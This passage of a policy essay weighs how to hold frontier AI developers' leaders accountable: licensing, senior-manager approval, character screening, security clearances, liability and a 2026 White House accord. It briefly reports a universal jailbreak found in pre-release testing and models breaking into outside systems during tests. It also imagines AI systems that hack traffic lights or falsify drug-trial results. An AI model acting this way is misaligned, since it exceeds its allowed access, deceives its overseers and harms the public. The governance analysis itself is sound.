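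Thomas's own design does include a personal licence. Any developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to join his organisation. Its models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even if only its own staff would use them. Each developer would designate safety officers, and those who sign off the evaluations could be required to hold a licence from the organisation.

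Thomas gives two reasons for licensing safety officers. The licence would make them personally accountable, and they could take it to another employer. They would also belong to a committee drawn from all the developers, which could report new risks directly to the organisation's board. Thomas borrows the idea for this committee from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American electricity grid. He hopes safety staff would gain a professional community outside their companies, as actuaries and lawyers have.

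The proposal avoids some of the problems with licensing every engineer, because only a few people at each company would need the licence and it would be tied to a definite act. Like Sharma's engineers, a safety officer who refused to sign off a dangerous model would be hard to replace, since any substitute would also risk losing their licence. She could also report the dispute to people the chief executive does not employ.

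However, Thomas would license the safety officer and not the chief executive. The chief executive would still decide what to train, how many people worked on safety and how long they had for tests, and could hire the most accommodating officer available. If a model narrowly passed its evaluations, the officer could sign honestly, and the chief executive could then release it with weak monitoring. The worst decision would be the chief executive's, but if the model later caused a disaster, only the officer would have a licence to lose.

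Thomas also leaves open what safety officers would have to prove to get a licence, and on what grounds they could lose it. These details matter because an officer who could lose her licence for approving a dangerous model, but not for blocking a harmless one, would have a reason to refuse approval too often. That may be acceptable for the most dangerous capabilities, but for ordinary releases it would soon make the system unpopular, and companies would look for ways around it.

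### A worked example: eight developers and 96 posts

Senior-manager approval could also cover the chief executive. Applying it to AI developers is an analogy with finance. The plans from Google, Hassabis and Bessent don't include it, so the details have to be invented. A simple numerical example gives an idea of its size.

Suppose the scheme covers eight developers, which is within the range of five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) place at the frontier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They also note that the leading companies change less quickly than their models do, which supports a scheme based on people too. If a company releases a model every few months but changes its head of research every few years, a regulator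 that takes two months over a decision is far too slow to approve each model but fast enough to approve each new head of research.

Suppose also that each developer has 12 listed posts.

| Posts | What they would answer for | Evidence beyond the standard checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, chair of the board's safety committee, one other independent director (3) | Challenging the executives and following up safety warnings | Ability to question a technical plan; financial and personal ties to the founder |
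| Chief executive, head of operations, head of finance (3) | Deadlines, budgets and the final decision to release | Dealings with earlier boards, investors and regulators; response to past warnings |
| Head of research, head of model training (2) | What to train, and when to stop a training run | Technical record; an interview about a run that shows signs of danger |
| Head of safety, head of security (2) | Testing, and protecting models from theft | Earlier evaluations or incidents they managed; a security clearance where needed |
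| Head of public release, head of internal use (2) | Where a model may operate and what it may do there | Knowledge of monitoring; a plan for shutting the system down |

Eight developers with 12 posts each would need 96 approvals at the start. If a sixth of the posts changed hands each year, the regulator would have about 16 new cases annually. Even if each case took an examiner 40 working days, the first round would occupy about 17 people for a year, and later rounds would need only three. That is a small workload for a regulator, so it could interview a candidate's former colleagues at length, which the FCA could never do for everyone it approves.

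A company appointing a new head of safety might first write a statement that puts her in charge of all tests before release and lets her delay a release until they are finished. It would also collect references from everyone who employed her in the last six years. The regulator would check these, speak to people who worked under her and people who hired her, and ask her to work through an imaginary emergency. It would then approve her, approve her with conditions, or refuse. Every year the company would have to report whether anything had changed.

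If the company later releases a model without a required test, the regulator can start from her statement and check whether she knew the test was missing, objected in writing, and used her power to delay. If she did and the chief executive overruled her, the regulator can turn to his statement, which makes him responsible for the final decision. This is the main advantage over licensing only the safety officer. But it depends on her having real power to delay, because a statement that gave her responsibility without authority would only make her a scapegoat.

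The standard checks would find little about a young founder with no former employers. Rejecting all such founders would exclude many of the people who have built the industry, but accepting them all would make the check pointless. One solution is provisional approval. The Treasury plans to give Britain's financial regulators more flexibility to approve senior managers for a limited time or on conditions. An AI regulator could likewise approve a young chief executive for 18 months, on condition that the company appointed an experienced chair, and then review his conduct.

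Sitting leaders would be harder to deal with. When the British regime began, people whom the regulators had approved under an earlier scheme could generally move to an equivalent post without a fresh assessment. AI has no earlier scheme, so a regulator would have to assess its sitting leaders from scratch. It could give them temporary permission and work through all 96 cases in a year, at eight a month. It might eventually have to tell a famous founder to leave a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would need very good evidence for that. A government might also use refusals to punish its critics.

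OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 illustrates what official powers might add. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. After he returned, an outside law firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The FCA's criteria include dismissal, and a regulator with similar rules could have demanded the documents and questioned the directors before he returned. It might well have approved him, but it would have decided on the evidence, whereas the outcome in 2023 depended heavily on his support from staff and investors.

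### Reaching a founder who has the votes but no post

A list of posts misses anyone who controls a company without working for it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin kept a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, when they gave up their executive jobs in 2019. They stayed on the board, but founders with a majority of the votes could leave the board too and still choose its members.

One post in the British regime partly addresses this. It covers senior people elsewhere in a corporate group who have significant influence over the regulated firm, such as an executive of the parent company who in practice decides the firm's strategy. An AI regulator could use a similar rule for a developer that belongs to a larger technology company, but the rule would not cover a shareholder who has no job in the group.

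Britain has a separate test for shareholders. FD Capital's *The FCA Fit & Proper Test*, a commercial guide, notes that the "controllers" of a newly authorised firm must be fit and proper, as well as its managers. Anyone who later wants to acquire 10 per cent or more of a bank's shares or votes also needs a regulator's approval. A scheme for AI could adopt the same threshold if it counted votes. Founders often hold special shares with ten votes each, so a founder who owns a small part of the company may control most of its decisions. New York's disclosure rule could miss such a founder because it counts ownership rather than votes.

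Requiring shareholders to be approved would add some cases to the 96, but probably not many. The regulator would ask a controlling founder much the same questions about honesty and past conduct as it asked a chief executive. It could skip the technical interview if he stayed out of the company's decisions. Approved managers could be required to record any instructions from him, so that the regulator could check whether he was staying out.

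A founder who failed the test would still own his shares. Making him sell them could be unfair and might hand control to someone worse. A milder remedy would let him keep the dividends but give his votes to independent trustees. The US government already accepts similar arrangements when a foreign owner controls a company that does secret defence work. American trustees vote the shares, and the owner keeps the financial benefit.

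Even trustees could not remove all his influence. The staff might have joined because of him, and the chief executive might owe him their career. If he gave the chief executive instructions in a private phone call, there would be no record unless one of the two made one. The regulator could punish an approved manager for following secret instructions, but only if someone reported the call.

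## The case for screening leaders for dangerous character

The records that bank regulators rely on can miss a ruthless person who has been careful. Some researchers would like to test people directly for character traits such as callousness before they take charge of a government, a large company or a powerful AI system.

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann make the fullest case for screening leaders for dangerous character in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They argue that people with certain traits tend to seek power and do great harm with it, and that advanced AI could make the harm permanent. A test for these traits that nobody could cheat would therefore be valuable.

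### The traits and the argument from history

By "malevolence" they mean very high levels of at least some of four traits, which psychologists call the dark tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with no interest in whether it is right.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness and a lack of guilt, often combined with boldness, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour.
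- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists think a single general tendency underlies them all. Each trait comes in degrees. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay, reports a survey of more than 37,000 people in which about a fifth agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked would then get two. Few of these people are dangerous, so a test would need a cutoff.

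The claim that malevolent people seek power rests partly on dictators such as Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot, and partly on studies suggesting that malevolent traits are unusually common among business leaders. Such a pattern is plausible because narcissists and Machiavellians want power more than most people do and have fewer scruples about how they get it. But Althaus and Baumann concede that many dictators rose in places where politicians unwilling to betray or kill their rivals were at a great disadvantage. Ruthlessness probably helps the founders of AI companies less, because they have to keep investors and researchers who are free to leave.

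The link between these traits and great harm is also uncertain. Political instability and extreme ideologies may explain the worst atrocities better, and the two writers accept that ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than personalities. They also suspect that historians look harder for malevolence in leaders who did terrible things. Their best evidence is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev did far less harm than Stalin, though they ruled the same country and broadly shared his ideology. This is persuasive about autocrats, but a chief executive has to deal with courts, shareholders and competitors, and can do comparable damage only if the technology gives him far more power than company bosses have had before.

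Dictators grow old, and they depend on soldiers and officials who may turn against them. Advanced AI might remove both limits. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Stalin with obedient, highly capable AI and a way to live forever, whose rule might never end. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* adds that some malevolent people approve of their own cruelty, so they would resist any later attempt to change their values. All of this is speculative, as Althaus and Baumann say of their own scenarios.

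Althaus and Baumann also describe a more ordinary danger, that a malevolent leader would take more risks and ignore warning signs while developing AI. This argument needs fewer assumptions, but it fits awkwardly with another of their claims. Psychopaths tend to take risks partly because many of them are impulsive, whereas Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are callous and cruel but control their impulses well. A test for cold, patient manipulators might therefore pass a well-meaning risk-taker, who could be just as dangerous in charge of a frontier developer.

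### Why the test would have to be impossible to cheat

Most existing tests for these traits are interviews or questionnaires. An ambitious candidate asked whether she feels guilty after hurting someone knows which answer will get her the job. Medical diagnoses don't help much, because doctors mostly diagnose people who have committed crimes or sought treatment, and the cleverest manipulators do neither. People can't rely on their own impressions either. President Truman met Stalin and believed he would keep his agreements.

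Many people suspected Hitler and Stalin early on, but anyone who said so risked reprisals, and others could dismiss the accusation as slander. Althaus and Baumann think a trusted test would have given everyone the same evidence at the same time. Their argument also applies to companies, where ten senior employees may each distrust a chief executive and do nothing because none of them knows that the other nine agree. However, a test can only settle the matter if nearly everyone accepts the result. If the chief executive's supporters called it junk science and had some good arguments, his critics would be no better off.

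The two acknowledge that such tests could go wrong. A government might use them to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Any test would fail some decent people and pass some malevolent ones. It might also be unfair to judge people by inborn traits they can't change instead of by what they have done. Companies might not want the tests, since a narcissist can be good at negotiating, motivating staff and charming the public.

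They also say that many of the world's biggest problems come mainly from incompetence, indifference and failures to coordinate. For AI this may be the most important concession, because a kind chief executive might act much like a callous one under the same commercial pressure.

### Proposals to test people at AI companies

Michael Watkins, who teaches leadership at a Swiss business school, applied the idea to AI in IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), written the week Sam Altman returned to OpenAI. Watkins compares AI to a potential weapon of mass destruction and points out that the US military screens the people who control such weapons. In ordinary technology firms, he says, an overconfident or manipulative chief executive can be good for business, and the worst result is usually that investors lose money. He would bar leaders found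 to be making "dark decisions" from AI firms.

He illustrates the screening with 40 statements under eight headings, including "I am a risk-taker" and "I seldom think about the effects of my actions on others." He says that this is not a real test and that trained psychologists would do the assessment. Even so, the list shows how easily a test can measure the wrong thing. Several statements are about anxiety, so a leader would do worse for admitting that she worries a lot about making mistakes, a trait many people would want in someone who handles a dangerous technology.

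*Risks from malevolent actors*, a short guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests making "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful new technologies. The charity knows of very little work on the problem.

*Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, a 2024 internet forum post by Jamie Harris, proposes giving hard-to-fake tests to political candidates, civil servants and staff at AI labs, perhaps starting with smaller AI companies. A company could test people when hiring, before promotions or during regular reviews. It could reject everyone above a fixed score or consider the score alongside other information. Harris expects the more flexible approach to come first. He is most hopeful about testing applicants, because rejecting an applicant is easier than dismissing an employee.

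That order makes sense for employees, but it is a problem for leaders. Founders are not hired, so they miss the stage when testing is easiest. A board could still test outside candidates before appointing a new chief executive, but it would find it hard to treat the score as just one piece of information. A board that learned a candidate was in the top two per cent for psychopathy would probably think about little else, and the number could ruin her career if it leaked.

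Harris argues that imperfect screening is probably better than none. This is true if the errors are random and the people who use the test remember how weak it is, but not if the most skilful liars pass more often than honest people do. Passing would then make the people the test was meant to stop seem more trustworthy.

### The dispute over whether such a test can exist

The most informed objection came from William McAuliffe, whose doctoral thesis was on how to stop people from faking tests of good and bad character. He told Harris in the comments that he had started the work hopeful and finished it much more pessimistic. His main finding was that tests that are harder to fake are also much noisier, so chance affects their results more. People can lie on a questionnaire to look better, but it may still be a better measure of an individual than a laboratory test whose result changes from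 one day to another.

McAuliffe thought that reducing the noise would require something very invasive, such as collecting, without permission, everything a person had ever written online. He also denied that researchers had neglected the problem. Psychologists have worked hard on forced-choice questionnaires, for example, in which people must choose between statements that sound equally flattering.

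Another commenter, Clare_Diane, agreed that questionnaires were useless for screening but thought reactions that people can't easily control were more promising. Researchers can record electrical activity in the brain, or measure how far the pupils widen at a distressing picture. They can also make a sudden noise while someone looks at an unpleasant image. Most people flinch harder than usual, and researchers look for those who don't. She admitted that many of the effects in such studies were small and that no single method would be useful by itself. She suggested combining several methods whose errors were unrelated.

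Suppose that each test has a correlation of 0.2 with the trait, where 0 is worthless and 1 is perfect. Averaging four tests with unrelated errors raises the correlation to about 0.38, and averaging ten raises it to about 0.54. Even ten tests would leave about 70 per cent of the differences between people in the trait unexplained. The gain is smaller if the tests share a source of error, such as a sleepless night before all ten.

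To find out whether a brain scan can identify malevolent people, researchers need people they already know to be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann point out that diagnosed psychopaths are a poor sample, because they differ from the controlled, successful psychopaths who escape diagnosis. A test could work very well on prisoners but fail on chief executives without anyone knowing.

Harris cites the US government's wide use of lie detectors, despite their unreliability, as evidence that institutions will adopt imperfect tests. But lie detectors also show the risk of relying on them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow, and the results helped to protect him.

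The commenter also suggested covert testing. Some police forces secretly set up situations in which an officer could steal or lie, and watch what the officer does. At an AI company, an investigator might pose as a contractor and offer to hide a failed safety test. This is more promising than a brain scan, because it examines conduct that matters in the job. Leaders who knew about such tests might also become more careful with every offer of that kind, which would be useful even if the tests never caught anyone. But a convincing trap for a chief executive would be expensive, and it would show only how he responds to a crude temptation, which the decision to release a risky model doesn't look like.

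She was less hopeful about asking colleagues, since a charming or frightening person can influence what they say. When another reader objected that many psychopaths can't keep up the act for long, she accepted that anonymous reviews could help, but less so for people with a lot of power, whose colleagues would worry about being identified. Interviewing people who have already left the company would partly avoid this.

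Later work has not produced the missing test. *What is malevolence?* states that no existing measure is proof against manipulation, especially by intelligent and well-adapted people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a related essay from July 2025 or later, concentrates on other remedies: stronger information security, control over the supply of computer chips, and AI systems that refuse to help anyone carry out a coup. It suggests screening the people whose ratings train AI models but makes no comparable proposal for the people who run the companies. One possible reason is that the other remedies seem easier to achieve. They also work when nobody has identified a leader as malevolent.

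### Reliability programmes for nuclear weapons

The military screening that Watkins had in mind exists, but it mostly doesn't test for dark traits. The US Department of Defense runs a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy, which builds the weapons, has its own version. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs must run a looser programme.

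| Programme | People covered | Checks | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (Defense Department) | Those with access to the weapons or to the systems that control them | Security investigation, medical records, an interview and drug tests, then continuing observation | A certifying official, often the commander, can suspend someone at once and later withdraw certification |
| Nuclear explosives and materials (Energy Department) | Those who handle nuclear explosives or large amounts of weapons-grade material | A high-level clearance, yearly medical and psychological assessments, a written psychological test at entry and every third year, and random drug and alcohol tests | A supervisor can take someone off the work immediately, and the person can ask for a hearing |
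| The most dangerous pathogens | Laboratory staff with access to agents such as anthrax bacteria or the Ebola virus | An FBI check for legal bars such as a serious conviction, and the laboratory's own assessment of suitability, before and during access | The laboratory can withdraw access, and the government can refuse or revoke its approval |

The nuclear programmes rely on continual observation more than on any single examination. Staff must report their own problems, such as a new prescription or a drink-driving arrest, and their colleagues' worrying behaviour. In the early 1980s the Defense Department's programme covered about 100,000 people and removed roughly three to five per cent of them each year, often for abusing drugs or alcohol. Most were probably not malevolent. The programme removed them because they had become unreliable, which is much easier to notice than a hidden trait.

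Private companies do similar screening. American nuclear power stations must give a standard personality test to anyone who wants unescorted access to their sensitive areas, and a psychologist interviews those whose answers raise concerns. The courts and the public have tolerated this for decades. An AI developer would therefore have a precedent for testing the people with access to its most dangerous systems.

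However, certified people can still behave badly together. In 2014 the US Air Force found that more than 90 missile-launch officers at one base in Montana, all in jobs that require certification, had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Investigators put much of the blame on commanders who treated anything less than a perfect score as a failure. Screening individuals did nothing to reduce that pressure, and AI companies racing each other to release models may create similar pressure.

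The nuclear programme also checks the officer who would turn the launch key, but not the president who would give the order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. The democratic argument for exempting the president is that voters choose him and no official should be able to overrule them on psychological grounds. That argument does not apply to the chief executive of an AI company, whom nobody elects. Still, because the programme exempts the president, it offers a precedent for vetting an AI company's engineers and security staff, but hardly any for vetting its leaders.

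### Screening scientists after the anthrax attacks

In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory that studied dangerous diseases. He died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted insider. The government wanted to know whether better screening could prevent another such attack.

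In May 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, advised against a national reliability programme for everyone who works with dangerous pathogens. The board found too little evidence that such programmes prevent insider attacks to justify the burden on laboratories, and it doubted that psychological tests could predict who would become a threat. It also feared that intrusive checks would drive good scientists out of the field. It preferred to build on the existing background checks through careful local hiring, attentive managers and a culture in which people report worrying behaviour.

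A second panel, made up largely of psychiatrists, then studied Ivins's medical records with a court's permission. Its report, finished in 2010, concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from secret work, and that the Army could have discovered this by following up the information it had. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, and most people with a psychiatric history are no danger to anyone. Still, its finding is compatible with the board's, because nobody had read Ivins's file properly, and doing so would have given the Army grounds to exclude him even without a good test for future poisoners.

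The government adopted a policy between the two positions. Rules introduced in 2012 require laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Each laboratory designs its own assessment, and the rules do not prescribe a personality test.

This history suggests that thorough investigation would screen AI leaders better than psychological measurement. An investigator who interviews former colleagues and reads old legal complaints may find that a candidate has repeatedly threatened people or lied to them. The candidate can see and answer this evidence about their character. An investigation would miss a dangerous person who had never been caught or had never had the opportunity to do harm, but current brain scans would probably miss them too.

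### Security clearances at AI developers

Althaus and Baumann compare the tests they want with security clearances, which show that people will accept very intrusive checks when enough is at stake. For a top-secret clearance, American investigators interview a person's friends, neighbours and former spouses, and may review psychiatric records. The official guidelines cover dishonesty, rule-breaking and some psychological conditions as well as debts and foreign ties, so a clearance is partly a judgement of character, though its purpose is to protect secrets.

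As of December 2026, no general American rule requires the staff or leaders of frontier developers to hold a security clearance. Those who work on classified government projects need one, like the employees of any other contractor. Developers can also run their own background checks, and the EU's voluntary code calls for checks on people who could access a model's weights.

The US government has begun to offer AI companies help with vetting. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced models. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help these agencies may give. The article, which is mainly about foreign employees, recommends three levels of checking. Most staff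 would need only a check of their immigration status and of official watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test them for help with weapons, would answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would need something close to a government security clearance, with continuing checks.

This is a sensible way to limit the burden, and like the reliability programmes, it vets people according to the damage they could do. By the same logic, the chief executive should be near the top of the list, since he can order someone else to switch off the safeguards. But the proposal does not mention him, because it selects people by their access to the system and is meant to stop theft and espionage.

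State law makes even this much difficult. In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. A witness told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a suspected spy should not get to read the assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect the investigation but leave a rejected employee with very little information for contesting the decision.

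Requiring full clearances throughout the industry would be a much bigger step, because they are normally available only to American citizens. Just Security cites a 2023 estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Limiting the requirement to the dozen or so most powerful people at each company would exclude far fewer people, though some of those leaders are foreigners too.

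Defence contractors already face a rule of this kind. Before an American company can receive secret information, its most senior manager, usually the chief executive, must hold a clearance at the same level. Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has held one because of the secret work his rocket company SpaceX does for the government. But companies can easily narrow the rule. They can exclude most other directors and officers from secret material instead of having them vetted, and a large firm can put the secret work in a subsidiary and exclude the parent company's leaders too. Such exclusions are adequate for protecting documents but would not be for AI, where the worry is about the orders a leader might give.

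A reliability programme for AI leaders would also need somebody to run it. A missile officer's commander can take her off duty the same day a colleague reports that she has been drinking. A chief executive's closest equivalent to a commander is the board, which a controlling founder can replace.

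## The case for regulating the company and punishing misconduct instead

A founder who can replace his own board is hard to supervise, so some people conclude that the law should limit what the company may do, whoever runs it, and punish its leaders only for misconduct. The United States already regulates drug companies this way. The Food and Drug Administration doesn't vet their chief executives, but a company may not sell a new drug until the agency has examined the evidence and approved it.

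### Why safety should not depend on who is in charge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the general argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted political thinkers to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule, as they had since Plato. He thought rulers had rarely been above average, so it made sense to prepare for bad ones.

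The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer. A regulator that approves a careful chief executive in 2027 learns little about how she will decide in 2030, after three bad quarters. Her successor may care less about safety than she does. A law against releasing untested models would still bind her then, and it would bind her successor too. Officials can also check whether a model was tested, whereas a vetting panel has to predict what a person will do.

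Freese (2026) makes the same point in a short essay, *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, noting that nobody relies on a chief executive's personal concern about salmonella to keep food safe. The comparison only partly holds for AI. Food inspectors have more than a century of experience with contaminated food and know what to look for, but many of the AI rules that would replace good judgement do not exist yet.

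Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks companies have already built many of the procedures they need. He argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that "what binds is a procedure that someone outside inspects." OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to restrain the chief executive, but it failed when it tried. Gadinis has more faith in procedures like Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses of AI, which has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once blocked the use of real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But that review sends some cases up to the chief executive, who would still make the decision even if an outsider could inspect it.

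### Tests, audits, boards and lawsuits

Testing a model before release is the closest equivalent to drug approval. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards on a wide range of subjects. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to tests by the companies and independent assessors.

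A rule about release doesn't cover a model that the company keeps for its own use. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would partly address this by placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators already do at large banks and nuclear plants. Government agencies would also sort models into hazard levels, each with its own safeguards. On-site examiners can object while the company is still making a decision, but they may become too friendly with the staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to another plant after several years for this reason.

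An auditor checks that a company did what it was supposed to do. That might mean picking ten recent releases, comparing their test records with the company's published safety plan, and interviewing the people who ran the tests. Gadinis points out that auditors need a written standard, since a company that had promised very little would otherwise pass easily. He would set standards the way international accounting does, where the standard-setting board broke away in 2001 from the industry that paid for it and its members gave up their ties to firms. Auditors need to be independent too. Enron paid its auditor about $52 million in 2000, and the auditor approved accounts that turned out to be false.

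Company law also gives directors some responsibility for safety. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, they must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee and no regular way of hearing about food safety. An AI developer's board could face a similar lawsuit if it never asked about dangerous capabilities. However, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so any damages would normally go to the company rather than the victims. Directors are also usually not liable for a bad decision if they listened to reports before making it.

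Lawsuits against the company can compensate victims directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove the company was careless. It would apply to disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by saying the model acted on its own.

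One reason for choosing strict liability is that developers are usually in the best position to prevent harm cheaply, as *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) notes from earlier research. Another, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), is that AI labs reveal too little about their testing for outsiders to establish who is liable when something goes wrong. The paper calls for developers to keep much fuller safety records. Good records would also help victims, because under the model bill they would still have to show that the AI model caused the harm.

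The threat of damages is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model at once, with a one per cent chance of a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected damage is $50 billion, so society would be worse off on average. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, less than it would gain. Trout recommends compulsory insurance, as in nuclear power. An insurer would have reason to demand precautions, but no insurer could pay out $5 trillion either.

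*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes reducing liability instead. Companies that joined a system of private oversight would be protected from ordinary negligence suits over harm users did with their models. They would still be liable under existing statutes and for harm from their own use of the models. This could be a good exchange if the private overseers were strict, but if they were lax, victims would lose the right to bring those suits and the public would get little in return.

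### The White House accord of September 2026

The US government has adopted several of these ideas, but only as promises. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI) with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, but Altman did not.

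Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models are supposed to establish:

- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
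- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all these people and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the agreement, as quoted in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

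A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. The White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. This prediction is optimistic, because the companies are competitors and cannot normally see inside one another's laboratories.

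*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between developers.

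The companies have made temporary promises before. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), leading developers promised to have people inside and outside their companies try to make their models misbehave. They intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering much the same issues took effect. More than three years later, Congress had not passed a law to replace them.

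The new accord at least has a timetable now. The White House said in December that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month, and they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord might also gain some legal force indirectly, because a director who ignored an auditor's warning would be easier to sue in Delaware than one who had received none. But such a suit would probably come after the damage, and the accord sets no standard for the executives themselves.

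### Proposals to punish executives

Giorgos Tsetis, who used to run the hair-supplement company Nutrafol, invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. He argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026) that AI executives should face personal legal consequences for decisions about safety, as they already can for misstating revenue to investors. Fines are often a tiny fraction of what these companies are worth, so executives can treat them as a cost of doing business. A leader may make billions from a risky decision and lose nothing personally if it goes wrong.

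He says that personal liability changed how he ran Nutrafol. He had a checklist of what to test, but the threat to himself made him worry about dangers that weren't on it and insist on hearing bad news early. He would reserve punishment for executives who knowingly release a system with serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

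Tsetis's support for stricter rules is more striking because his investments would give him a reason to oppose them. But he also thinks accountability would win the public's trust and help the companies succeed. His evidence is his own experience at one firm, and other executives might react differently. If the law punished only those who knew about a danger, a cautious chief executive could protect himself by telling his staff not to put bad news in writing.

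In *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (Resilience, 2026), the economist Dean Baker calls criminal liability the simplest approach. He would welcome sensible regulation but doubts that the Trump administration would appoint anyone fit to provide it, and he doesn't expect its Justice Department to prosecute in the public interest. He therefore looks to state prosecutors and civil suits. His examples of harm include an AI system that hacks a city's traffic lights and causes fatal crashes, and one that falsifies the results of a drug trial. Courts could deal with such cases after the event, but not with human extinction, which Baker sets aside.

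Senator Bernie Sanders wants to prosecute chief executives "when their products break the law." Sanders (2026) argued in an October post that anyone who phoned in a fake murder tip, applied fraudulently for 20 visas and hacked websites would be arrested, and that AI bosses should face the same standard. He also called for a pause in advanced AI.

The comparison leaves out intent. Someone who phones in a fake tip usually means to deceive the police, while a chief executive may not have known that his company's model would do the same. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes this as one of the main obstacles, because often no single person at the company intends or foresees the harm. It suggests borrowing an Australian approach called "systems intentionality," under which a court could infer a company's state of mind from the way it works. A developer with a poor safety culture and no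 proper testing would count as reckless. This would help convict the company but not the people who ran it.

### How food and drug law convicts executives without proof of intent

American food and drug law can hold executives criminally liable for their company's violations even if they took no part in them. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a crime to ship contaminated or mislabelled food or drugs across state lines, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent for the basic offence. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president, although he had no personal part in the illegal shipments. The justices accepted that this could be hard on an innocent person, but they preferred to place the burden on someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger" than on customers who could not protect themselves.

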